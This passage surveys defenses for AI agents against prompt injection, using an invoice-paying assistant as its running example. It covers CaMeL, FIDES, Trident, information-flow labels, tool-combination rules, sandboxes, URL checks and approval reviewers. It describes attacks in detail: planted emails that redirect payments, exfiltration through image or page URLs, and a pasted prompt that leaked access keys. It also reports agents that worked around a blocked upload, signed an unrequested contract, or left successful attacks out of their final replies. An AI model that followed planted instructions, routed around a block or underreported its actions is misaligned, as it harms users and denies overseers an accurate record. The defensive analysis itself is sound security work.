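Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give an example of map-reduce that is close to the invoice task. An assistant looks through files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is counted as an invoice, which its author could have achieved by submitting a real one. In their similar résumé-screening example, text in a résumé can inflate that résumé's score, but it can't make the system reject everyone who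 worked for a certain company.

The patterns protect less when the permitted tools are powerful. In another case study, an assistant that organizes files commits in advance to using only search and move commands. Planted text can't make it use other tools, but could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Restricted answers can also leave more room for attack than they seem to. For a coding agent that needs outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model reduce the documentation to a formal list of methods, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wonders whether a creative attacker could fit something harmful into a method name. The list also omits the examples and explanations that make documentation useful.

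### CaMeL and the invoice task

Willison proposed the dual-model design in April 2023. For the invoices, the privileged model would prompt the quarantined model to find the account number in an email, with the answer stored as `$account`. The privileged model would then call `pay_invoice` with that variable. The email can't add a step, because the privileged model never reads it. But the quarantined model does, and may put the stranger's account number in `$account`.

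Debenedetti and colleagues, a team led from Google DeepMind, pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds two pieces of ordinary software: an interpreter that runs a program and tracks where each value came from, and a policy that allows or refuses each tool call. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls it the first defense he has seen that claims strong guarantees. He had criticized earlier proposals for adding more AI, because if a detector catches 99% of attacks, attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

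Suppose the user types "pay this week's supplier invoices", and the inbox contains the stranger's fake invoice from Harbour Paper. The privileged model sees only the user's sentence and the tool definitions. From these it writes a program in a restricted version of Python, which might look like this:

```python
messages = search_inbox("invoice", "2026-11-30")
for message in messages:
    email = read_email(message.id)
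    invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
        f"Extract the invoice details from: {email}",
        output_schema=Invoice,
    )
    pay_invoice(
        invoice.account, invoice.amount, invoice.number
    )
```

The program then runs as follows:

1. The interpreter calls `search_inbox` and `read_email` and stores the stranger's text in `email`. It records that the text came from outside the company.
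2. The quarantined model reads the email. It may well believe the paragraph about the new bank account, but it has no tools, and its answer must consist of an account, an amount and an invoice number.
3. The interpreter stores the answer in `invoice` and records that it came from `email`.
4. The program reaches `pay_invoice` with the stranger's account number. Before making the call, the interpreter passes the policy the tool's name, the arguments and the record of where each argument came from.

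If the email had also asked for the company's contracts, the program would not have sent them, because it has no step for that. But the program already included a payment, and the stranger has supplied one of its values, so the stranger will get the money unless a suitable policy blocks the payment.

Dividing the work this way can also improve privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so a company could run a small model in that role on its own computers and rent a large model to write the programs. The large model's provider would never see the emails.

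### Labels and policies

CaMeL attaches labels, which Debenedetti and colleagues call capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. The technique, called information-flow control, is decades older than language models. In its simplest form, each value is either trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from several values takes the least trusted label among them:

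$$\ell(y) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

Here $y$ is the new value, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the values used to compute it, $\ell$ gives a value's label, and $\sqcup$ selects the less trusted of two labels. If a program adds an invoice amount from an email to a delivery charge from the company's own price list, the total is untrusted.

Secrecy labels work similarly. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list who may read each value. Anything computed from two values may be read only by people on both lists. If Anna and Ben may read a contract, and Ben and Carla may read a budget, only Ben may read a summary of both. A policy can then block the summary from being sent to anyone else.

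The company still has to decide what the policy for `pay_invoice` should require. The next table compares four possible rules. In the last column, the program has been changed to take the supplier's name from the email and get the account from `get_supplier`.

| Rule for `pay_invoice` | Stranger's account, taken from the email | Honest invoice, account taken from the supplier's record |
|---|---|---|
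| No restriction | Pays the stranger | Pays the supplier |
| The account and amount must both be trusted | Refuses | Refuses, because the amount came from an email |
| Only the account must be trusted | Refuses | Refuses, because the name used for the lookup came from an email |
| The account must come from a supplier's record, however the program chose the record | Refuses | Pays the supplier |

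The second rule would stop the assistant from paying any invoice that arrived by email. It is close to a rule for bank transfers in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL. The third rule fails because a tool's result inherits the labels of the tool's inputs. Somebody outside the company influenced which record the program looked up, so by the strict rule the account is untrusted even though the company maintains the record.

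The fourth rule does what the company wants, but it makes an exception that lets a stranger choose which supplier the company pays and how much, though not the account. A person has to decide whether this is acceptable, because tracking can't determine that.

The fourth rule would also refuse the program shown earlier, which never calls `get_supplier`. CaMeL would detect this only at the first payment, after searching the mailbox and reading an email. CaMeLoT checks the program before any tool runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it describes the path to the privileged model, which can rewrite the program. CaMeLoT can also check rules about order, such as requiring a call to `propose_payment` before any call to `commit_payment`.

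Labels can miss some of the influence that untrusted text has on a value. Suppose a program sets `new_bank` to "no", then changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a change of bank. If the email doesn't mention one, the program skips the change and `new_bank` keeps its trusted label, even though its value now reveals that the email mentioned no change. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this kind in CaMeL. Garby and colleagues note that leaking one such bit would be unremarkable by the field's standards, but the example shows that a guarantee depends on exactly what the interpreter tracks.

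### When labels block useful work

An ordinary agent keeps everything it reads in one context, so it effectively has one label. Once an untrusted email enters the context, all the model's later output is untrusted too. If the policy allows payments only in a trusted context, the assistant can't make any payments after opening its first email.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, which researchers can run with or without planted instructions. They compared a basic agent with their own design, FIDES, which stores untrusted results in variables that the planning model doesn't see. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

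| Setting | Basic agent, no policy | Basic agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policy blocked more than half of the banking tasks and most of the Slack tasks that the basic agent could otherwise complete. It blocked fewer travel tasks because it let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as they didn't leak private data. FIDES recovered some of the lost tasks outside travel. On average, it completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same kind of policy, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, which made better use of the variables.

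With the policy on, no attack genuinely succeeded against either agent. Without it, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. Hiding the text therefore made successful attacks rarer, but the policy provided the guarantee against them.

FIDES also lets the planning model receive limited answers about hidden text. If a user asks the agent to create a calendar event for any meeting request in three emails, the planner's next step depends on whether the emails contain one. The planner can query the quarantined model for a yes or no, so an attacker can influence only one bit and cannot pass an instruction to the planner. A policy can then allow the calendar call, though the event's details may still be false.

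*Trident* (2026) explains why labels spread much further in an agent than in a conventional program. In a program, the influence of a condition ends when the branch ends. An agent that chooses its next step after every result has no such end point, so each later action inherits every label so far. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's context. This is a disadvantage when the model needs that data to plan.

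### CaMeL's results

In the latest version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. For a bank transfer tool, that security would be well worth the seven-point drop in tasks solved.

Other researchers have found a much larger drop in task completion. In *Trident*'s tests without attacks, CaMeL completed 42.3% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while undefended agents completed 82.5% and 86.6%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw's own design, which keeps the ordinary agent loop, completed 59. The differences may come from the models, the adapters that connected CaMeL to the benchmark, and what happened after a refusal. In *Trident*'s tests, a refusal ended the run, whereas in normal use the system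 might ask the user.

The security results agree much better. None of 629 attacks succeeded in *SecureClaw*'s run, and *Trident* reports a success rate of 0.0% over 909. But AgentDojo has become an easy security test. The undefended Sonnet 4.5 agent also had a 0.0% attack success rate, and it completed 86.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.8% for CaMeL. On that evidence alone, a company using Sonnet 4.5 that added CaMeL would complete far fewer tasks under attack and gain no measurable security. The reason to add it anyway is that CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack, and benchmark attacks are weaker than those from someone who studies a particular company.

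Newer test cases show that CaMeL can reduce successful attacks but completes few tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly generated attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defense and in 2.5% with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defense tested. CaMeL's task score was 27.5%, while another defense scored 90% and let through 7.5% of attacks. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which studies attacks that tamper with the user's own task, reports a task success rate of about 13% for CaMeL, with or without an attack.

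Part of the drop in task completion comes from weak models that write poor programs. *CapLite* (2026) compares defenses on 15 small models and reports that CaMeL completed 27.2% of tasks under attack on average, against 50.2% for undefended agents. CapLite, which uses a simpler plan without code, completed 29.0%. CaMeL did better than CapLite on two Gemma models that wrote programs reliably, because programs can loop over records, unlike CapLite's plans. In 43% of CapLite's failures without an attack, the plan had left out a change the task needed.

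### Attempts to recover the lost usefulness

The Trident paper describes a system that lets an agent change its plan after reading untrusted data but limits that data's influence. One model plans, another reads untrusted text, and a third writes the policy for the task before any of them reads that text. Ordinary software checks everything the three models produce.

The planner can issue queries that have a fixed set of answers, and the software counts the information in each answer. A query with $k$ possible answers counts as $\log_2 k$ bits. Suppose the company has three suppliers on file. One query checks whether an email contains an invoice (1 bit), and another identifies which supplier sent it (about 1.58 bits). However cleverly a stranger writes the email, it can produce only $2^{2.58} \approx 6$ combinations of answers. The account number could be almost anything, so it isn't available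 as an answer. The payment policy takes it from the supplier's record.

In general, if the administrator sets a limit of $\beta$ bits for answers and $\sigma$ bits for signals such as "call refused", an attacker can choose among at most

$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

different runs, as an outside observer would see them. *Trident* includes a computer-checked proof of this bound. In practice the bound is loose. The median run on its harder benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, and even 24 bits allow almost 17 million runs. The limits were also set too high to have any effect in the main tests. *Trident* attributes the results to hiding the text, the policy and the user's review of unusual calls.

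That harder benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them the untrusted content determines part of the plan. The next table shows runs under attack, assuming a careless user who approves every request.

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Attacks succeeding, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks succeeding, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
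| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with user approval | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

If the user instead rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no attack succeeded against Trident or against FIDES with approval. The strict designs don't rely on the user to catch attacks, but they complete hardly any tasks. Trident's extra models also make it more expensive, at $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with at most $0.045 for an undefended agent. FIDES with approval, a simpler design, completed more tasks than Trident on Sonnet 4.5.

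*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) drops the advance plan. It removes passages that match fixed patterns from untrusted text, lets the model read the rest, and checks where each action is going. A recipient or account must appear in the user's request or come from a structured field that a trusted tool returned. In the invoice example, the agent could pay the account in the field returned by `get_supplier`, but not one that appeared only in the body of an email. AgentDojo's standard attack never redirected an action in tests with three models, and the check added less than one model call per task on average.

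The check adds little overhead because it covers so little. The sender of an email is a structured field, so the check could allow a reply to the stranger. If the email had led the model to include a confidential contract in that reply, checking the recipient wouldn't help. The rule can also be too strict, because SPILLWAY treats an account number that appears in free text as untrusted even if a trusted field contains it too. If a legitimate invoice printed Harbour Paper's correct account number, the payment would fail the basic check and need a fixed exception or approval from another model.

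*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) uses a model to extract only the data the task needs, in the expected format, before a tool result reaches the agent. Combined with a second check, this brought average attack success on AgentDojo below 1%. But the extracting model still reads the attack, and no mechanism outside that model enforces the result. A false account number can also pass, because it has the same format as a real one.

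### Where the guarantees end

CaMeL guarantees that the system will follow the program and the policy, but it doesn't catch mistakes in either one. Even under the fourth rule for `pay_invoice`, a stranger's email could make the company pay Harbour Paper €42,000 for an order that never existed. The money would go to a real supplier rather than a thief, but the payment would still be wrong. If the company keeps purchase orders, the policy could check the amount against them. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL has not solved prompt injection, partly because users have to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who quotes them, has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to think through.

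An attacker can also exploit the text that an agent is permitted to write. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case study of an email assistant, the user asks for a reply to a message from an attacker. A fixed plan ensures that the assistant sends only a reply, but planted text could still make the assistant search for extra information and hide it in the reply in invisible characters. The dual-model version has a similar weakness, because the quarantined model can write the hidden text into its draft and the privileged model passes the draft on without reading it.

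CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types. If a user pastes the stranger's email into the chat and adds "please deal with this", the privileged model, which reads only the user's messages, now reads the attack too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust in user input as a gap, along with manipulated outputs and side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing.

The same thing can happen without a careless user when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL's program and interpreter but with no policy on tool calls. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction, and the second put the summary into a request to the third. The third agent treated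 that request as its user's words, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the summary to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their broader tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The flaw is therefore real, but ordinary benchmark attacks rarely exploit it. An office assistant that asked an accounting firm's agent to pay an invoice would need the same separation, and the two companies would have to agree on it.

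These designs are most limited on tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this limit to matter little for an email assistant, since untrusted data should very rarely decide which actions it takes. *Trident* argues nearly the opposite, that agents are most useful when their next step depends on what they have just read. Which view seems right depends partly on the benchmark. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data in this way, and on those CaMeL and FIDES completed between 13.7% and 21.9% of attacked runs.

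On ReplanInject, CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, the policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though it contained nothing from an attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. A better model might fix the extraction failures, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their design reduced stronger models' performance less. But CaMeL did no better with Sonnet 4.5 than with GPT-4.1, so better programs don't seem to be enough when they have to be written before the email is read.

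The problem is extreme for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the program has to anticipate what each screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for these computer-use tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

Paying invoices fits these designs fairly well because the user has named the action, a loop can handle any number of emails, and the company has a trusted record of each account. The request "Deal with whatever Harbour Paper is asking for" fits much worse, because the supplier might want a payment, a signed form or a new delivery date. Trident completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs on tasks where the content decided which actions to take. A user who says "do what this email says" lets whoever wrote the email choose the actions, and *Trident* concludes that no policy can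 always tell the user's intention from the attacker's.

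## Permissions, limits and human approval

A company can limit the harm its agent can do even if it can't always tell its user's intention from an attacker's. Willison's test is to consider what a hijacked model could do with its tools, and it applies equally to a model that has misread an amount.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source–sink analysis, a traditional software security method, to address the problem in ChatGPT. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so developers list them and look for paths from sources to sinks.

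| Tool | Can bring in a stranger's text | Gives access to private data | Can change something or send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_inbox` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `read_email` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `get_supplier` | Only if suppliers can edit their own records | Yes | No |
| `pay_invoice` | No | No | Yes |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |

A stranger's text can enter through either mail tool and affect how the model uses the last two tools. The assistant's displayed answer is also a sink if it can contain images, as EchoLeak showed. Because invoices arrive by email, the company can't remove the sources and has to work mainly on the sinks.

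### Rules for combining tools

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Sometimes one server provides all three, as when GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and create pull requests that exposed that code. More often, users create the combination by connecting several servers. Model Context Protocol treats risk as a property of the whole session because the safety of a tool, such as one that searches email, depends on what else the session includes.

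Willison advises removing one of the three abilities, usually the one that sends data out. But his rule covers only data theft, so the invoice assistant could still pay a stranger even without `send_email`.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to two of three properties in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. In Meta's example, a mail assistant could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, by working without any real data, or by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

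David C of the NCSC favors a third rule, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

The three rules give different answers for different assistants.

| Assistant | Willison's three abilities | Rule of Two | Privileges drop to the writer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, with all five tools | Unsafe | Needs supervision | Can't pay or send once it has read a stranger's email |
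| The original without `send_email` | Acceptable, if transfers carry no free text | Needs supervision | Can't pay once it has read a stranger's email |
| One that reads a public web form and can cancel any meeting-room booking, with no private data | Acceptable | Acceptable | Can't cancel other people's bookings |
| One that reads only messages from Anna in finance and can pay | Acceptable | Acceptable | Can pay whatever Anna may pay |

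The meeting-room assistant illustrates an objection to the Rule of Two. Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison points out that this combination can cause harm even without private data, and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta's team agreed and reworded the diagram. The rule is best read as a minimum, and Meta calls it a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires.

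The privilege rule is the strictest. Taken literally, it would stop the assistant from paying any invoice that arrived by email. But anyone may send a company an invoice and have it considered, so after reading a stranger's email, the assistant could still be allowed to call `propose_payment` but not `commit_payment`. A person or a fixed rule would then have to commit the payment.

Meta's rule applies to each session separately, so an agent can start a new session with an empty context and a different pair of properties. This works only if nothing untrusted carries over. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that more and more of an agent's context persists between sessions, in memory files and shared folders, and that an instruction planted in any of these returns every time the agent starts.

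### Narrow credentials and spending caps

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, measures an agent's power by the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. For the original invoice assistant, that outcome could be transferring the company's whole bank balance to a stranger. Limits in ordinary code can make the worst outcome much less serious, whatever the model does.

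One such limit is on credentials. OpenAI recommends starting each task with a token that records who requested it and what it covers. The agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each valid only for a particular service and action. On Friday, the assistant might get credentials to read mail received since Monday, look up suppliers and propose payments, all for one hour. If it then followed a planted instruction to search last year's contracts, the mail server would reject the request. The one-hour limit mainly restricts what a thief can do later with a stolen credential. It does less against the attack itself, because the model may act seconds after reading the email.

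Ideally the model never has access to the real credentials, so it can't leak them even if it is deceived. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how this works when Claude Code runs in the cloud. A proxy, a program that relays requests, attaches the real access token only after checking that the agent is sending its code to the permitted branch of the user's repository.

Spending caps limit the loss directly. If the accounting service pays out at most $D$ euros a day at the assistant's request, and the company notices a theft after $t$ days, then

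$$\text{loss} \le D \times t$$

A cap of €15,000 a day and a check of the bank statement every seven days would limit the loss to €105,000. A cap per payment is not enough, because a deceived assistant can make many payments. The service also has to track the daily total, since the model could miscount or split a payment.

An agent can stay under a spending cap and still make a payment that isn't part of its task. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and renews it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, but the agent has signed a contract that nobody asked for. Preventing this requires a rule about the kind of action, such as allowing payments only against an existing purchase order.

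### Lists of permitted recipients

The company could allow payments only to accounts on file and emails through `send_email` only to the finance team. Both rules are easy to enforce, and the first would stop the theft in the running example. But an approved destination can permit more than its approver intended.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could reach only internet domains on an approved list. The list had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. Outside researchers planted a file whose hidden instructions made Claude upload the user's other files to that service with the attacker's access key, which put them in the attacker's account. Anthropic now regards approving a domain as permission to use every function it offers. It fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token.

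Letting an agent send email can be unsafe even when the only recipient is its user. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. Outside images in those messages could leak data to an attacker when the user opened them. Salesforce had a list of domains its agent could load images from, but one of them had expired, and security researchers registered it.

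If the assistant may email only the finance team, its messages should be plain text, and the company should review the list of approved recipients when people leave or domains change owners.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts a program to certain files and network addresses. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files in its working folder and sends all internet traffic through a proxy. Anthropic stresses that an agent needs both restrictions. An agent with free network access could send out any private file it can read, and one with free access to files could change the system's settings to get around the network restriction. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because Claude could work inside it without asking.

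A sandbox also helps when the dangerous instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of access keys and send it to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defenses that compare an action with the user's request could not detect a problem, because the user's own prompt asked for the action. Blocking the outside address or hiding the file from Claude would have stopped every attempt.

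Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Security teams that evaluated Cowork couldn't use their own software to see inside the virtual machine where it ran. Anthropic lets them retrieve logs afterward, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### OpenAI's check on web addresses

As in EchoLeak, an agent can leak data just by loading a web address that contains the data. Limiting the agent to a list of trusted sites doesn't fully prevent this, because many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses.

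OpenAI's protection, called Safe Url, checks the exact address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A separate program explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address, ordinary code looks for it in this record.
3. If the address is there, it existed independently of the conversation and probably contains none of the user's data, so ChatGPT loads it.
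4. If not, ChatGPT has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may share information from the conversation.

An attacker can still extract data through which addresses the agent visits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, gives the example of a site with 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit. Planted text could make the agent spell out a secret by visiting the page for each character in turn. Each visit reveals one character, or $\log_2 36 \approx 5.2$ bits, so a 22-character account number takes 22 visits. Rehberger suggests never loading the same page twice in a session, which would make repeated characters harder to send. He also warns that the check protects only the features in which OpenAI's developers remember to use it.

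Claude's tool for reading web pages would follow links on pages it had already read. Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by following such links one letter at a time. Anthropic then removed the tool's ability to follow those links.

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts outgoing requests much further. Willison likes it because the restrictions don't rely on a model's judgment. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

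### Why these limits also contain mistakes

These limits apply regardless of why the model requested an action. A cap that stops a thief from taking €42,000 also stops the assistant from paying €42,000 after misreading €4,200. The limits also apply when an agent tries to work around an obstacle. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked the attempt, and a sandbox without access to the site would also have blocked it.

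The assistant could stay within its limits and still make a mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier a permitted amount, so some payments need a further check.

### How people handle approval prompts

An interface can require a person to approve an agent's actions, but people approve almost every request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. This alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

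A better test is whether people refuse a prompt they should refuse. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

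The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, which may explain part of their carelessness. It doesn't obviously explain why they became more careless as the prompts accumulated. Anthropic also has a product to promote as the alternative.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Users examine plans more closely, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. They may disagree with plans more often than with commands, but a plan also gives them something they can judge.

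### What the agent's reply leaves out

An agent's final reply often doesn't disclose a successful attack, so users who skip the approval prompts may not spot the problem there. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, tested four models with planted instructions on 949 combinations of user task and attack from AgentDojo. They used another model to judge whether the reply after each successful attack disclosed the attacker's action. With the strongest existing attack and no defense, the share of successes that the reply didn't disclose ranged from 50% (GPT-4o-mini) to 83% (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

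Lee and colleagues found that an agent's reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last, so it can leave out an attack even when the model isn't scheming. The agent had stopped after the attacker's action in 71% of the cases where the reply disclosed the attack, and had returned to the user's task before replying in 68% of the cases where the attack stayed hidden. An attacker can exploit this by also telling the agent to return to the user's task, which increased the number of hidden successful attacks for every attack and model they tested.

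All four models are fairly old, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether real users would notice an attack. But an invoice run follows the order that tends to hide one. The assistant might pay a stranger, then two real suppliers, and only then write its summary.

### What a payment approval screen must show

The host should build the approval screen from the call it is about to make and the company's own records. If a deceived model writes the text, the text will reflect the deception, perhaps by describing the payment as a routine one to Harbour Paper. It might also repeat the claim in the stranger's email that someone has confirmed the new account by phone.

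The arguments alone would not be enough with the original `pay_invoice` either. They include an account number, which few people would recognize, so the host has to look up whose account it is. A useful screen for the repaired tools would show at least the following.

| On the screen | Where the host gets it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Paper, account ending 4417 | The supplier's record | A payment to the wrong company |
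| Account last changed in March 2023 | The record's history | A recent change of bank |
| €4,200.00, with an order for €4,200.00 | The payment preview and the purchase order | A misread or inflated amount |
| Invoice 1187, not paid before | The payment ledger | A duplicate |
| Invoice details taken from an email sent from outside the company | The host's log of the run | An invoice that nobody has checked |

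Reviewers must be able to see the whole amount and account without scrolling, which wasn't possible in some of the clients tested in 2025. If a value doesn't match the records, the screen should show the mismatch first. OpenAI similarly advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect and its destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

Approval should apply only to what the person saw. EMILIA Protocol, a company that sells approval software, ties each approval to one tool, one caller and one exact set of arguments, and lets it expire. If the amount changes after an accountant approves a payment, the payment needs a new approval. A general approval for the session would let the changed payment through.

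### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which a second model, instead of a person, reviews Claude's actions. Claude can read files and edit those in the project without review. Anything riskier goes through a fast yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If that check blocks the action, a slower check reasons about the case and can overrule it. If the action is still blocked, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three such blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude has to stop and involve the user.

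The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This means the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and text planted in a web page never reaches the reviewer.

In its first tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some code changes didn't authorize Claude to overwrite their history.

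The reviewer still did far better than the 1,053 testers. It blocked 937 (89.0%) of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

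The evidence about planted instructions is harder to interpret because the models provided most of the protection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. In August 2026, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent tests. He doubts that any reviewer could catch a project whose instructions tell the agent to run an innocent-looking program that steals data.

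A reviewer that can't see tool results also can't tell whether an invoice's account number came from the supplier's record or a stranger's email. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches earlier tool results for the passage each argument came from. Another model then checks that passage for planted instructions. This check might well miss a false account number, but the same search could supply the last line of the approval screen, which tells a person where the details came from.

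Anthropic itself recommends that people review important changes to live systems. A bank transfer surely deserves the same care.

### What the receiving service knows

Suppose the accounting service receives a valid request, made with Anna's login, to pay €4,200. If Anna had filled in a form and clicked "pay", that would be fairly good evidence that she wanted the payment. With an agent, the login shows only that Anna connected the assistant at some point. The request may have come from her, from an email the agent misread, or from a stranger. OpenAI likewise writes in its guide that a valid credential gives access to a system but doesn't authorize everything an agent might do there.

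With delegated identity, the agent has an identity of its own and acts for a named person within stated limits, instead of logging in as that person. In simplified form, the task token might contain this:

```json
{
  "user": "anna",
  "agent": "office-assistant",
  "task": "pay supplier invoices received since 2026-11-30",
  "allowed": ["get_supplier", "propose_payment"],
  "daily_limit": "15000.00 EUR",
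  "expires": "2026-12-04T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The service can now refuse a call to `commit_payment`, apply a lower limit to agents than to people, and cut off the assistant without locking Anna out. Its records can also link each payment to the person, agent and task behind it. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps, because a token can remain valid after the agent stops, and revoking the token doesn't stop work already in progress.

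Refused calls are worth recording too, because a run of failed calls may be the first sign of an attack. David C expects attackers to need several tries to get one right.

The token shows that Anna started the task, but not that she wanted this particular payment. For that, the service needs a signed record of her consent. Anna's phone could hold a private key $k$ and, when she approves, compute

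$$s = \text{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{supplier}, \text{account}, \text{amount}, \text{invoice}, \text{expiry})\big)$$

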